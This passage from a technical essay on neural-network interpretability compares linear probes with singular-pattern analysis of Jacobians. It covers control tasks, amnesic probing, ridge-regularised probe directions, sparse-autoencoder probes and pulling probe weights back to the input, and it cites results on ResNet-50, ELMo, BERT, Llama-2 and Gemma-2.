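2. Give every class a score, Wh + c, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Adjust W and c until the correct labels get high probabilities, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Measure the error on new inputs.

Step 3 is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

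They probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error fell from 94% at the first block to 31% at the last. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the image, so the early probes had 256 inputs and the last ones had 2,048. Having more inputs favours the later layers but doesn't fully explain the drop, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

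When the probe error falls from one layer to the next, the later layer has made information about the class easier for a linear classifier to read. It can't have added any information, because it computes its numbers from the previous layer's. Even random layers make the information easier to read to some extent. In a small MNIST network that Alain and Bengio hadn't trained, the probe error fell from 8% to 2%.

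### Five differences

| | Linear probe | Singular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Needed for training | Not needed, but the patterns have no names |
| Data | Many inputs, one fixed direction | One input, with new patterns for the next |
| Where the direction lies | Hidden layer | Network's input |
| What counts as success | Low error on new inputs, better than a control | Few patterns reproduce most of the matrix |
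| What a positive result shows | A linear function can read the property from the layer | How the computation at this input splits into perpendicular parts |

(The right-hand column describes SPA and the SVD of a Jacobian. PCA of recorded activations falls somewhere in between.)

The need for labels may not be much of a burden. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a few positive examples can be enough for a reliable probe.

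I think the difference in what counts as success matters more. A probe can fail a held-out test, but singular pattern analysis always returns patterns, and someone then has to decide whether they mean anything. Golden uses word lists to name singular vectors without labelled data, but no held-out test can show that those names are wrong.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising the answers, because it has weights of its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a fake task. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible tags at random and use that tag wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help here, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

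*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

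The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the fake one, where the tags are random, so we can learn much less about ELMo from its accuracy. The linear probe also memorises a lot, even though people choose it for its simplicity: it gets 71% of the random tags right.

Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. The probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer, but that layer is closer to the raw words, so the probe may be using word identity as a shortcut. A linear probe on an untrained version of the network, which has learned nothing about how words combine, supports this suspicion. It reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

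Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is absent, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which a language model certainly represents.

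Researchers still use control tasks, and now tailor them to the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help when patched into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control. Their average advantage in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

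Control tasks for probes serve roughly the same purpose as randomisation tests for heatmaps. Both can reveal when a method's results don't depend on the network, but neither shows what the network does with the information.

### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, erasing it should change the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, try this on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words:

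1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that they have no component along the probe's directions.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

The control removes the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly. Accuracy is this high because this version of the test leaves the word visible in the input.

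| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The first row shows a well-known kind of result. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information does not harm performance. Removing part-of-speech information, however, lowers performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by less than 5.

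The last row is much weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random already destroys nearly everything.

Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between how accurately a property can be probed and the damage from removing it. But they studied only six properties, too few to detect anything except a very strong correlation.

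The result for phrases partly depends on the set-up. When BERT has to guess a hidden word, as it was trained to do, removing information about phrase ends slightly lowers accuracy, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowers it to 57.3%. The removal also happens just before the output, so an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries.

It took 18 rounds to erase a simple yes-or-no property such as the start of a phrase. Deleting one probe direction would have left much of the information for the network to use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Likewise, seeing no change after deleting a single singular vector would not show that the network didn't need the information in it.

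### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Even when the network does use a property, an accurate probe may find a direction that has almost no effect on it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why with the principal components of the recorded activations, which are the singular vectors of the centred data. In these coordinates, a regression probe's weight on each component is

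weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of *ridge* regularisation, a penalty on large weights. An ordinary least-squares probe has λ = 0.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and a component is unrelated to the target. Sampling noise still gives them a small covariance, so least squares gives the component some weight. This weight is larger when the component varies less. It is typically about 0.01 if the component's standard deviation is 1, and about 1.1 if the standard deviation is 0.01. With λ = 10,000, the weight in the second case drops to about 0.0001.

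Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, with probes for the birth year of famous people. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. They compared the probes with a direction trained directly to make this swap work:

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
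|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error is also 13.7 without any intervention, so the probe that reads the birth year best is useless for changing it. The ranking of the three directions in one column is the reverse of their ranking in the other.

These numbers slightly exaggerate the two extremes. There was no separate test set, and with 4,096 weights for 8,000 examples, a least-squares probe is bound to fit some noise. They also chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest error after the swap. But the same thing happened in a toy transformer where they could enumerate every input, so overfitting to a sample can't be the only cause. There the least-squares probe was 89.8 degrees from the direction that worked, which is almost perpendicular, while the ridge probe was 28.9 degrees from it.

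This is closely related to Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. In their two-channel example, x = s(1, 0) + ε(1, 1), let s and ε be independent with a variance of 1. Working through the algebra, a ridge probe for s points along

(1 + λ/n, −1)

With no penalty, the ridge probe's direction is (1, −1), the filter. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches (1, 0), the signal's pattern, but the probe reads the signal somewhat less accurately.

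We could get a similar effect by fitting an ordinary probe to only the top principal components. Ridge shrinks the contribution of low-variance components, while this method removes them. Both would fail for a property encoded in a low-variance direction.

Regularisation doesn't fix every mismatch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds near-perfect probes in two models that handle both images and text. Editing one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but −7.3 points in BAGEL, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Editing 16 directions in BAGEL didn't produce a selective effect either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks probes into sparse features. Removing features that the probe shared with the model's decision flipped outputs much more often than removing features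 that only the probe used.

### Do features found without labels make better probes?

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so results with them give some evidence on whether an unsupervised decomposition helps to read out a property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics from grammar to front-page headlines, and ran them through Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them.

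The baselines were five ordinary methods that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression and regression on principal components. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better final results if methods using the sparse features were also available.

With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner who could also choose sparse features would pick them for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average. Having that choice didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. In direct comparisons, logistic regression also did better than sparse features with noisy labels and with test data that differed from the training data. One sparse feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into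 French.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the sparse features could draw on every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

There was one interesting exception. In a well-known grammar dataset, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse feature matched the majority vote much better than logistic regression did. That makes sense, since a probe learns its labels' mistakes, and a feature learned without labels has no reason to. (Logistic regression could still help to find suspicious sentences.)

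This result is a reason not to assume that directions found without labels will be better at capturing a property that we can label. But it doesn't show how well singular vectors would do. The practitioner always uses the best ordinary method, so the headline result doesn't show how well principal components did by themselves, and SPA wasn't tested. Prediction is also only a proxy for understanding, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

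### Pulling a probe back to the input

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a layer's activities and adds a constant, which makes it one more neuron on top of the layer. Szymanski and colleagues' theorem covers any neuron, so the probe has its own switched linear projection. If p holds the probe's weights and c is its constant, then

probe's switched weight = Jᵀp
probe's switched bias = pᵀb̂ + c

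where b̂ now holds the switched biases of the whole layer. This gives a hidden direction a picture in the input space, with a name attached.

For the probe n₁ + n₂ in the example network, the switched weights at the input (2, 1) are (2, 1) and (1, −2), which add up to (3, −1). The biases 1 and −2 add up to −1. The probe's value is therefore 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4, which matches the sum of the activities, 6 − 2. At this input, raising x₁ raises the probe's value and raising x₂ lowers it.

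At (0.2, 0.2), the same probe has the switched weight (−5, −9), the bias 7 and the value 4.2. This value is close to the previous one, but raising x₁ now lowers it. A probe's direction in the hidden layer is fixed, but its switched weight on the input changes whenever a switch does.

A few details affect the picture:

- If the probe reads the layer after its ReLUs, n₂ is off at (2, 1) and drops out. The weight becomes (2, 1) and the value 6.
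- If the probe has several classes, we should pull back the difference between two class scores.
- If we apply ICD to the probe, we get (3.6, 0.4). Adding the ICD vectors of n₁ and n₂ gives (4.4, −0.4) instead, because ICD squares the weights. We therefore can't get the probe's own ICD vector by mixing SPA's patterns.

The pull-back shows what the probe responds to at one input, but it doesn't show what the network uses. Even a probe with random weights has a pull-back. Suppose the network's final output is n₁ − n₂, which has the switched weight (1, 3) at (2, 1). Moving the input by (0.3, −0.1) raises the probe's reading by 1 but leaves the output unchanged. So it's worth pulling back the output as well and comparing the two pull-backs.

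### Testing singular vectors with labels

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of SVD patterns and linear probes on the same layer. The closest work is *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), which reports that singular vectors of attention matrices robustly match features in a model whose features can be observed directly, and that theory predicts this under a range of conditions. However, these are singular vectors of weights, not patterns for one input.

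The pull-back suggests a way to do the comparison. With the SVD of the Jacobian, the probe's switched weight is a mixture of the singular patterns, just as Ostrow and colleagues show for the token directions of the Jacobian lens:

Jᵀp = σ₁(u₁ᵀp)h₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀp)h₂ + …

For each input, we can calculate how much of the squared length of Jᵀp comes from each pattern. Squaring also makes the patterns' arbitrary signs irrelevant. If the same pattern supplied nearly all of the squared length across many inputs, we could reasonably give that pattern the probe's name.

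But there's a trap. At (0.2, 0.2), the singular values are 7.29 and 0.96, and these are the shares for four different probes:

| Probe | Share from pattern 1 | Share from pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ + n₂ | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| n₁ | 98% | 2% |
| n₂ | 99% | 1% |
| n₁ − n₂ | 8% | 92% |

Almost any probe would seem to match the first pattern because that pattern's singular value is so large. A fair test would compare the real probe with random probes or with probes trained on a control task. The last row also shows that a property can depend mostly on the pattern with the smallest singular value.

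The test is simpler for directions that stay the same across inputs, such as principal components. We can use the amount of each component as a one-number probe, or count how many components a probe needs. Alain and Bengio describe a 2011 study by Montavon, Braun and Müller that counted components, using a nonlinear version of PCA. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a linear classifier needed fewer components from deeper layers to do well.

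With hundreds of directions and dozens of labels, some pairs will match by chance, so the final score has to come from data that wasn't used to find the match. Some false matches will still pass this test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse feature that picked out headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, but it appeared to respond to strings of numbers. To catch a case like this, a researcher would have to change the numbers in a headline and check whether the feature's activation changes.
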